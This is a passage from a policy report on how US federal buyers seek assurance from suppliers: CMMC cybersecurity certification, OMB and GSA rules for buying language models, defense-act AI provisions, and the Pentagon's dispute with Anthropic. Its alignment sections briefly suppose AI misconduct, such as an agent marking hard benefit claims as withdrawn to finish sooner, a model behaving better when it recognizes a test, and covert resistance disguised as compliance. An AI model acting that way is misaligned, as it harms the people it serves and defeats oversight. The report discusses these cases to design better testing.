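Many contractors have continued despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC services, already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. Redspin's respondents may be more committed to certification than most contractors, but large customers can still ask contractors for a certificate that the government has stopped demanding.

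### Lawsuits or inspections

Lawsuits cost the government little to administer because it does not need a staff of assessors, and an honest company pays only for the security it promised. The penalties also give an engineer or security manager a reason to speak up, which a yearly inspection cannot do.

But the government must prove a falsehood, and it usually learns of one from an insider. Penn State and Raytheon employ specialists who can recognize a false score. A machine shop with 20 employees may rely on one outside technician and have nobody who understands what the owner signed. The False Claims Act does not apply if the owner honestly did not know that the shop's security was poor. Small suppliers, for which certification is most expensive, are therefore the least likely to be sued.

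Before a company receives any sensitive data, an outside assessor can find a gap that the company never noticed. The Cyber AB claims that there is "absolutely no substitute" for such checks. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the audits and the MORSECORP case support its view that self-assessment has failed. Its argument that small firms can afford certification is weaker, because it relies on the fact that about 80 percent of the assessment firms are small businesses that passed the same assessment, and those firms specialize in security.

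The benefit of certification is also unproven. Nobody has published a comparison of break-ins at certified and uncertified contractors. A simpler test would compare the scores that the 2,000 certified companies gave themselves with what assessors found on their first visit. The Defense Department already has both sets of results, in separate systems. If the two were usually close, the department could rely on self-assessment for most suppliers and inspect a few. Companies that volunteered early were probably better prepared than the rest, so a large gap between their own scores and the assessors' findings would be a particularly bad sign.

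For now the department depends mainly on liability. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, from a North Carolina business center, concludes that enforcement has relied more heavily on accurate self-assessments since the pause. The promised government assessments could make false scores riskier, but only if there are many of them. With 1,000 random inspections a year among 80,000 companies, each company would have a 1.25 percent chance of being inspected in a given year, far below the 32 percent at which lying stopped being profitable in the example above. The department could still use those inspections to estimate what share of its suppliers' scores is accurate.

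## What federal AI contracts now require of language models

The federal rules for buying AI models rely mostly on disclosure and promises, which place little burden on vendors. A vendor hands over documents about its model and promises to make reasonable efforts to ensure the model answers factual questions accurately. The government also reserves the right to test the model and to stop using it. Most of these rules come from a December 2025 OMB memorandum on agencies' purchases of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and a GSA contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026.

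### Two principles for language models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It tells agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles":

- Truth-seeking. The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
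- Ideological neutrality. The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued as memorandum M-26-04, tells agencies how to carry out the order. It applies to any LLM an agency buys, whatever the intended use. It does not bind national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it there. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. An agency that downloads a model under a free open-source license does not have to apply the requirements, but should check the model against the principles before using it.

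Every solicitation or order for an LLM after December 11, 2025 had to include terms on the two principles. Agencies were to amend existing contracts where practicable before extending them. By March 11, 2026, they also had to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

M-26-04 expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Two years is a short time for a procurement rule. OMB took 21 months to get from its 2022 attestation memorandum to the first deadline for collecting forms. M-26-04 could start faster because it mostly requires documents that AI developers already write.

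### What the vendor hands over

In every solicitation for an LLM, the agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out proper and improper uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarizes training, known risks and test scores
- help for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to complain about outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough

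A developer with commercial customers probably has most of the required minimum on its website. In that respect, the minimum resembles the Orange Book's C2 class, which vendors could meet with their standard products.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, such as when the public will talk to the model directly. The enhanced list includes training steps that affect factual accuracy, the developer's standing instructions to the model, content filters, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It also covers training done abroad, changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator, and the methods and results of bias tests. A reseller that has added its own filters or instructions may have to disclose them. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where possible, demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

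One bias test that Vought mentions uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for a speech supporting a tax increase and then for one opposing it, and repeat this for 200 disputes. If the model refuses five requests from one side and 40 from the other, something is probably wrong. But a model that refuses all 400 requests would look balanced on this test. And where the evidence strongly favors one party's factual claim, a truthful model should treat the two sides differently, so a vendor that tunes its model to equalize the scores could make it less truthful.

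Vought requires each agency to obtain enough information to decide whether a model complies, but sets no passing score for this or any other test, so two agencies could read the same system card and reach opposite conclusions. Agencies that buy through a reseller may get less information, because the reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

### Material to eligibility and payment

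Vought also tells agencies to state in the contract that these requirements are material to eligibility and payment. The stated purpose is to let an agency terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The statement could also help the Justice Department prove materiality in a False Claims Act case, although the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* that such a label is relevant but not decisive. The case for materiality would be weaker if the agency knew of slanted answers and kept paying.

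Some of the information a vendor submits would be easy to disprove if it were false. If a company reports a benchmark score of 92 and its own records show 71, the case would resemble that of MORSECORP, whose consultant had told it that its reported security score was wrong. A claim that a model is neutral is much harder to disprove, since people disagree about what neutrality requires and the order forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does more to keep vendors' paperwork accurate than to ensure the quality of their models' answers.

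### GSA's first draft

GSA runs large contracts through which other agencies buy technology, so a clause in those contracts can reach many vendors. On March 6, 2026, five days before agencies' deadline to have their new policies in place, it published draft clause 552.239-7001. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond the two principles.

Much of the draft concerned data. The government would own everything its employees typed into a model and everything the model produced for them. Vendors could not use this material to train or improve AI models, and would have to keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. These terms stayed largely the same in the next draft.

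A license provision allowing the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" caused more trouble. It also prohibited the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also concerned vendor limits of this kind. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. So a vendor would have had to lift its usage rules and switch off some filters, but apparently could have kept any refusals the model had learned in training.

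Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* pointed out that removing a model's refusals can conflict with the truth-seeking principle. Developers sometimes make a model refuse questions on subjects where it is unreliable, and without the refusal it could give a confident but false answer.

The law firm also doubted that vendors could comply with a rule to use only "American AI Systems", with no components made or controlled by a foreign entity. A typical model from an American company might rely on data labeled in Kenya, open-source code from laboratories around the world and chips made in Taiwan.

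GSA also proposed to run automated tests on the working system at any time, using its own benchmarks, and vendors would have to provide the tools. The benchmarks would count as government data, so a vendor that obtained the questions could not train its model on them. This is a sensible protection, because a model that has seen the questions can score well without being any better. Vendors objected that GSA would have no duty to show them how it had reached an unfavorable result.

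GSA extended the comment period from March 20 to April 3 and delayed the clause because industry reacted badly, as Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reported.

### What two rounds of comments changed

GSA published a second draft on June 17. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the agency said it wanted feedback before choosing between a class deviation and formal rulemaking. It held a listening session in July, took written comments until August 3, and released the final text in late September. The table shows how the main terms changed.

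| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | When an LLM processes government data, unless the LLM is incidental or part of a common commercial product | When the government buys an LLM, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes through it |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | A duty to ensure that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" on factual answers; most of the neutrality language gone |
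| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Terms pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | Up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Up to 25 percent of the order |

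The June draft addressed several of the March objections. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA dropped the "any lawful purpose" license and the ban on refusals. The government would get only the commercially available features it needed for the contracted work. The draft replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of models under American control, and it allowed incidental foreign components.

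Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further concessions. Vendors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. GSA would have to give a vendor written notice of a violation, enough information to understand the finding, and a chance to correct the problem before the vendor became liable for the cost of removing a system.

GSA became stricter on the two principles, though. It deleted the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor would have to ensure that its model complied. Pullin and colleagues warned that a company could no longer excuse a violation by pointing to its AI supplier's commercial practices. A reseller would have been promising the compliance of a model that it had not trained and could not inspect.

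More than 75 comments followed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the two principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts to follow the principles. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the terms for developers of open-weight models unworkable. A developer that posts a model for anyone to download may not know that a federal contractor is using it, and has no contract in which to accept new duties.

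Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected to the neutrality principle for a different reason. They feared that officials would use it to punish vendors whose models gave answers the administration disliked.

The final text follows several of these comments closely. GSA adopted a standard of reasonable efforts. Nvidia had argued that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the terms now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Following a suggestion from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, the clause now protects records that reveal how the government works, even if they do so only as a collection. A list of the times when an agency's analysts used a chatbot may contain nothing sensitive, for example, but a year of such lists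 could show when the agency was dealing with a crisis.

The June draft had exempted LLMs inside common products such as word processors, but vendors lost that exemption in the final clause, which expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The change matters because many federal employees are likely to first use an LLM in software their agency already owns.

### The clause in force

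GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, so it binds contractors before any formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately in new contracts and could choose to add it to old ones (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It remains in effect until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation. GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts with thousands of vendors (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

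The clause covers chatbots, agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) and similar systems. It is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses AI only in its own internal systems. Where it applies, it overrides the vendor's ordinary terms of service.

The main quality requirement is that the contractor use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual prompts with accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Because this duty concerns the contractor's work, records of training choices and tests could satisfy it even if the model sometimes gives wrong answers. No developer can honestly promise that an LLM will always be right, so a stricter standard would mostly have produced false promises. But the wording also makes a violation hard to prove, as does the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" on the attestation form. The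 sentence ends with a separate requirement, worded as a "must", to acknowledge uncertainty, and it is unclear whether reasonable efforts would satisfy that requirement too.

GSA cut its list of unbiased AI principles but did not remove them entirely. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Tillipman, quoted in the article, said that GSA could do only so much while the executive order stood. M-26-04 still requires agencies to include terms on both principles in their contracts, so a cautious agency may add its own neutrality language to an order placed through GSA.

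The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that does any of the following to a significant degree:

- makes the model's outputs more biased
- weakens its safety guardrails or behavioral constraints
- makes it perform worse or answer less truthfully

This provision addresses a problem with both Orange Book and Common Criteria ratings, which applied to one version of a product while customers ran another. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the agency may not notice.

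The seven-day rule's weakness is that it covers only changes. If a vendor finds that an updated model follows dangerous instructions twice as often as the old version, it has to report that. But the rule does not seem to apply if the vendor discovers that the model has followed dangerous instructions at the same rate since the agency bought it. The vendor also judges whether a change is material, and a vendor that runs few tests will have little to report. A separate rule gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, but a hidden flaw in a model is not necessarily a violation.

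The government keeps the right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she did not know exactly what "ideological content" meant and that people could interpret it very differently. The right to test may be the strongest part of the clause, because the buyer can examine the product itself instead of relying on the vendor's account. Its value depends on agencies having people who can design the tests, and Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found that agencies lacked this capacity.

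The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension lasted only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Suspension is easy when an agency has just started using a model, but once thousands of employees rely on it, the agency may be as reluctant to stop as the Justice Department was with Microsoft's GCC High. The financial penalty is modest. On a $2 million order, a vendor would owe at most $500,000 toward removing its system, and only after a termination for cause.

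### Open models

The final clause distinguishes three kinds of openly available AI. A fully open model has public architecture, weights, code and datasets. An open-weight model has public weights, but its training code and data are not released. An open-LLM component is free and open-source software that forms part of an LLM.

The clause contains terms on where a model comes from and whether a foreign entity controls it. Contractors need not pass those terms down for fully open models or open-source components, but they must for open-weight models. One security argument for the distinction is that outsiders can search a training set for planted examples only if the developer has published it. But few outsiders have the time to search such a large dataset, so a model can qualify for the exemption even if no one has inspected its training data.

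The line may also disappoint the companies that asked for relief, because many of the best-known downloadable models are open-weight. Their developers may still avoid the passed-down terms, since a developer that posts a file and never handles government data would not count as a subcontractor under the new definition. In that case, only the contractor that chose the model would have to answer for its origin.

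### Three sections of the 2026 defense act

Congress has approached the subject through defense security, in three sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025.

Section 1512 gave the Defense Department 180 days, or until June 16, 2026, to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of its AI systems. The policy has to address attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with a model or hiding instructions in text the model will read.

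Section 1513 calls for a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for companies that develop or host AI for the department. The framework is to cover risks such as disloyal employees, poisoned training data and model theft. The department is to build on existing schemes such as CMMC and then write the requirements into its acquisition rules. It had to send Congress a progress report by the same day in June.

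Section 1533 required the department to set up a team from several of its offices by June 1, 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team has until June 1, 2027 to produce a common framework for these assessments, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028.

It is unclear whether the department met the three June deadlines. Section 1513 has probably become harder to carry out, because in July the department suspended the outside inspections that would have been the main way to enforce a CMMC-based framework. None of the three sections obliges an AI vendor to show the department anything until the department writes a requirement into a contract.

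### Who must show what to whom

The table sorts the requirements by the property they are meant to secure.

| Property | Who must show what to whom |
|---|---|
| Data protection | Under GSA's clause, the contractor shows the government that it and its subcontractors follow the data rules, using the terms it passed down, subcontractors' attestations and records of how it vetted them. |
| Security | A cloud provider shows FedRAMP and the agency that its service meets federal security requirements. Under section 1513, AI companies would also show the Defense Department how they protect their models. |
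| Output quality | Under M-26-04, the vendor gives the agency a use policy, a card, user guides and a feedback channel, plus bias tests if asked. Under GSA's clause, it makes reasonable efforts on factual accuracy and supplies documents on request. |
| Alignment | No vendor has to show that its model is aligned. Under GSA's clause, the contractor reports weaker guardrails or behavioral constraints, and the government may test for safety. |

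Data protection has the most developed rules of the four, probably because agencies have used contracts for decades to restrict what suppliers may do with their information. It is also the easiest to put into a clause, because a lawyer can write "do not train on our data" without settling any scientific question. However, an agency would struggle to detect a violation.

### How near the rules come to alignment

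No federal rule in force requires a vendor to provide evidence of alignment before the sale, that is, to show why the agency should expect the model to behave as intended even in situations nobody tested. Several rules cover part of this.

Truth-seeking comes close to alignment in one respect, since honesty is part of alignment. But both M-26-04 and GSA's clause treat it as a property of answers to factual questions. An AI agent clearing a backlog of benefit claims could do serious harm by marking the difficult ones as withdrawn to finish sooner, without anyone having asked it a factual question. Although GSA's clause covers agents, its accuracy requirement is much better suited to chatbots.

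Of the provisions in force, the seven-day notice comes closest to covering agents that act against their users' wishes, because "behavioral constraints" could include whatever prevents them from doing so. Through the notice, the agency learns that the constraints have become weaker, but it may never have seen evidence of how strong they were at the start.

GSA's right to test for safety could supply some of that evidence. Suppose an agency runs 3,000 realistic tasks and the model misbehaves in none of them. The agency can then be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misbehavior on tasks of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. If it gives the model a million such tasks a month, up to about 1,000 failures a month would still be consistent with the test. The 1-in-1,000 bound doesn't apply to tasks unlike those in the test, and it would be too optimistic even for similar tasks if the model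 behaves better when it recognizes a test.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test AI before deployment and to write an impact assessment if the use is "high-impact", meaning it could seriously affect people's rights or safety. These duties fall on the agency and concern one planned use, so they don't require a vendor to explain how the model would behave in other uses. GSA's March draft would have made contractors supply information for these assessments.

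Both of GSA's drafts also required a way to trace how a model had reached its output, including a summary of the intermediate steps. Such records would help an investigator determine what the agent in the benefits example had done. They are weaker evidence of what it would do next, and a summary written by the model might omit the step that mattered.

System cards may contain the best existing evidence of misbehavior, because developers can use them to report tests for deception, sabotage and similar conduct. M-26-04 requires a card but not those tests. It also discourages agencies from requesting them, since any request beyond the minimum should concern actions directly relevant to the two principles. An agency could therefore demand a vendor's scores on political prompt pairs more easily than its results on whether an agent disobeys instructions.

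Section 1533 may eventually become the first federal rule to require evidence of alignment in the full sense. That would happen if the Defense Department's assessment framework covers how models behave outside their tests and the department requires a good result before buying a model. The act leaves most of these decisions to the team writing the framework.

In a footnote to M-26-04, Vought already allows agencies to use a vendor's disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, provided the solicitation lists the relevant factors. An agency buying an agent could therefore announce that it will give credit for strong evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is supervising it. A vendor without such evidence could still bid but would have a commercial reason to produce some.

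## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: a buyer that rejects a vendor's limits

In the software programs, the government wanted more assurance than vendors offered, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over restrictions on a product it already used. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to drop its remaining limits on military use. Anthropic kept two of them. Within a week the president had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could apply that label.

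### From supplier to supply-chain risk

The fullest account is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out mostly undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By July 2025, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, FedRAMP High authorization, and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

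That fall, during talks about adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Under such a contract, the military must still follow the law when it uses a model, but not the vendor's usage policy.

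On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

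Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal designation is dated March 3. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

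### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two supply-chain laws. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010. It lets the secretary exclude a company from national security systems because an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress. The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that act can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in California and one in Washington.

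| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | Every federal agency | Lin ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company that does business with the military | Lin ruled against it; the government conceded that no statute authorized it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin ruled against it |
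| Exclusion under the 2018 act | The Pentagon and contractors working on its information systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in September |

Lin blocked the first three measures on March 26 and gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

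The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in Claude's continued use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April, the court had declined to suspend the exclusion during a military conflict. It weighed that conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which quotes the April order.

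On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest the law was meant for other kinds of threat. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

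### Excluded without failing an evaluation

When a product fails an evaluation, the vendor can fix the problem the examiner found and try again. Anthropic's exclusion rested instead on a prediction about what the company might do. Claude had already passed the government's security reviews. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before deployment, using prompts that imitate real tasks. The Pentagon searched its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim in court to have found any.

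Anthropic also had no obvious fault to fix. Lin concluded from the government's filings that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have been enough to avoid the measures.

The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. An update is a newly trained model, which the department tests before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own "moral and policy judgments" into a future version.

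That second concern, about a quality the buyer cannot easily observe, evidently mattered to the judges. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later voted for the government. The dissenter, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach".

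But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If the danger is that nobody can see what training has put into a model, switching vendors does not remove it. The Pentagon would need evidence about how each vendor's model behaves.

The government answered that it no longer trusted Anthropic in particular. Trust matters more when a buyer cannot inspect the product, and a company that objects to some military uses has a motive to interfere with them. But a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract without voicing its objections.

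### Limits on use and evidence about behavior

The disputed limits were promises by the customer. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so deleting them would have changed the contract without changing the model.

An "any lawful use" clause does not remove refusals built into the product. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this.

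Unlike a usage policy, evidence about a model's behavior helps the customer predict what the model is likely to do and leaves the decision to the customer. Suppose tests show that a model mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in 4 of every 1,000 images. A usage policy might forbid the customer to select targets with the model, but an officer who thinks the vendor shouldn't set that policy would still have good reason to want the error rate.

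Amodei based the limit on lethal autonomous warfare largely on evidence of this kind. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Better test results could in principle remove that objection. The surveillance limit was only partly about reliability. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which a tester could measure. It also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, a concern that testing cannot resolve.

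If the two sides had separated these questions, the Pentagon could have rejected both limits and still asked for the test results behind them. It already ran its own tests, and Congress has ordered it to develop a common testing framework. In that respect it resembles the buyers in the software cases, which wanted evidence they could not get from the product alone.

### Who should decide what is lawful

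Hegseth argued that the commander in chief and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can remove a supplier's chief executive. If a dozen suppliers each had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might have to check all of them before acting.

The government also pointed to a practical problem. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

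This is a good argument for refusing Anthropic's terms and buying elsewhere. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument is much weaker as a reason to order the federal housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, or to bar a defense contractor from using it in unrelated commercial work.

Critics of the government can answer that a large customer can remove safeguards as well as add them. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before anyone threatened it. The January strategy covers every AI contract, so any company that wants to sell AI to the Pentagon must accept the same term. GSA's March draft would have extended a similar license to civilian agencies, but GSA removed that provision in June.

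The threatened penalties went beyond the loss of government sales. The invented company in the first section would lose $2 million a year by complying with a federal requirement, so it left the federal market. If leaving also put $3 million of its private profit at risk, it would do better to comply. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would have put similar pressure on Anthropic.

### Rivals and revenue

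Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic. Lin's ruling describes the terms of that deal only through a leaked memo in which Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed a reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

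The evidence of commercial harm is mostly forecasts. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Since its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, nearly all of that loss would have come from other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

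The government cited reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June as a sign that the label had done no damage. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures since March. Nobody has published a figure for how much rivals gained in sales.

Contractors have had to guess how far the exclusion reaches. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin that the designation under the 2010 law did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, or as a general tool for writing Pentagon software. After the September ruling on the 2018 act, a Law360 article by lawyers, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology trade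 group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk.

### Whose intentions an aligned model should follow

Nobody in this dispute proposed requiring alignment evidence, so the Pentagon did not reject such a requirement. Its arguments against Anthropic suggest that it might welcome such evidence if supplying it gave the vendor no say over operations. But a single dispute, with open political hostility on one side, is weak evidence of how the department would treat an ordinary technical requirement.

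Defining alignment by what developers and users intend leaves a gap when the two want different things, as they did in this dispute. The Pentagon feared a model that would quietly follow Anthropic's wishes over its own. Anthropic did not want Claude to carry out certain lawful orders. If a contract required only an "aligned" model, each side could claim that the model it wanted was the aligned one. The contract would need to specify whose instructions the model follows when they conflict, and what it should do with an order it will not carry out. For example, it could require the model to refuse openly and never pretend to comply while doing the task badly. Testers could then check for the hidden resistance the Pentagon said it feared.

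Such a requirement would also depend on vendors being candid, because they know their models' weaknesses better than any agency does. In February Anthropic told the Pentagon that its product was not reliable enough for a particular use, and within days it was dropped as a supplier. Lin found that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism, so other vendors may conclude that they can still report weaknesses in private. But 38 people working at major AI companies warned the court that the measures would discourage open discussion of the technology's risks. If they are right, vendors will be less willing to show a government buyer unfavorable test results.

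## Proposals to make evidence of alignment a condition of sale

Several researchers and advocacy groups want federal buyers to ask suppliers about the model itself and buy only if the answers are satisfactory. The Pentagon and Anthropic, by contrast, argued over what a customer may do with a model. Among the main proposals, one would test for dangerous capabilities and another would check how suppliers manage risk. A third calls for outside audits that would cover alignment along with much else, but none demands alignment assurance specifically.

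### A safety review before federal sales

In May 2026 the White House was deciding how to respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, urged officials to screen the most capable new models from larger developers before public release, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The government would test how much a model could help with cyberattacks and weapons development, and developers would have to pass to be eligible for federal contracts.

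Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends selecting developers for review rather than individual models, because the base model, the software built around it and computing power together determine a system's capabilities. Testers who looked only at the base model could miss much of what the finished product can do.

A pass would give an agency little evidence of alignment. A model that is useless for building weapons could still mark difficult benefit claims as withdrawn to finish sooner. A model that is very good at finding security flaws might fail even if it does exactly what its users ask. Agencies want such models to defend their networks. Reviewers could pass capable models with strong safeguards, but they would then need evidence that the safeguards work.

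President Trump chose a milder approach in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2. Developers may volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the resulting framework was confidential and asked Trump to publish it.

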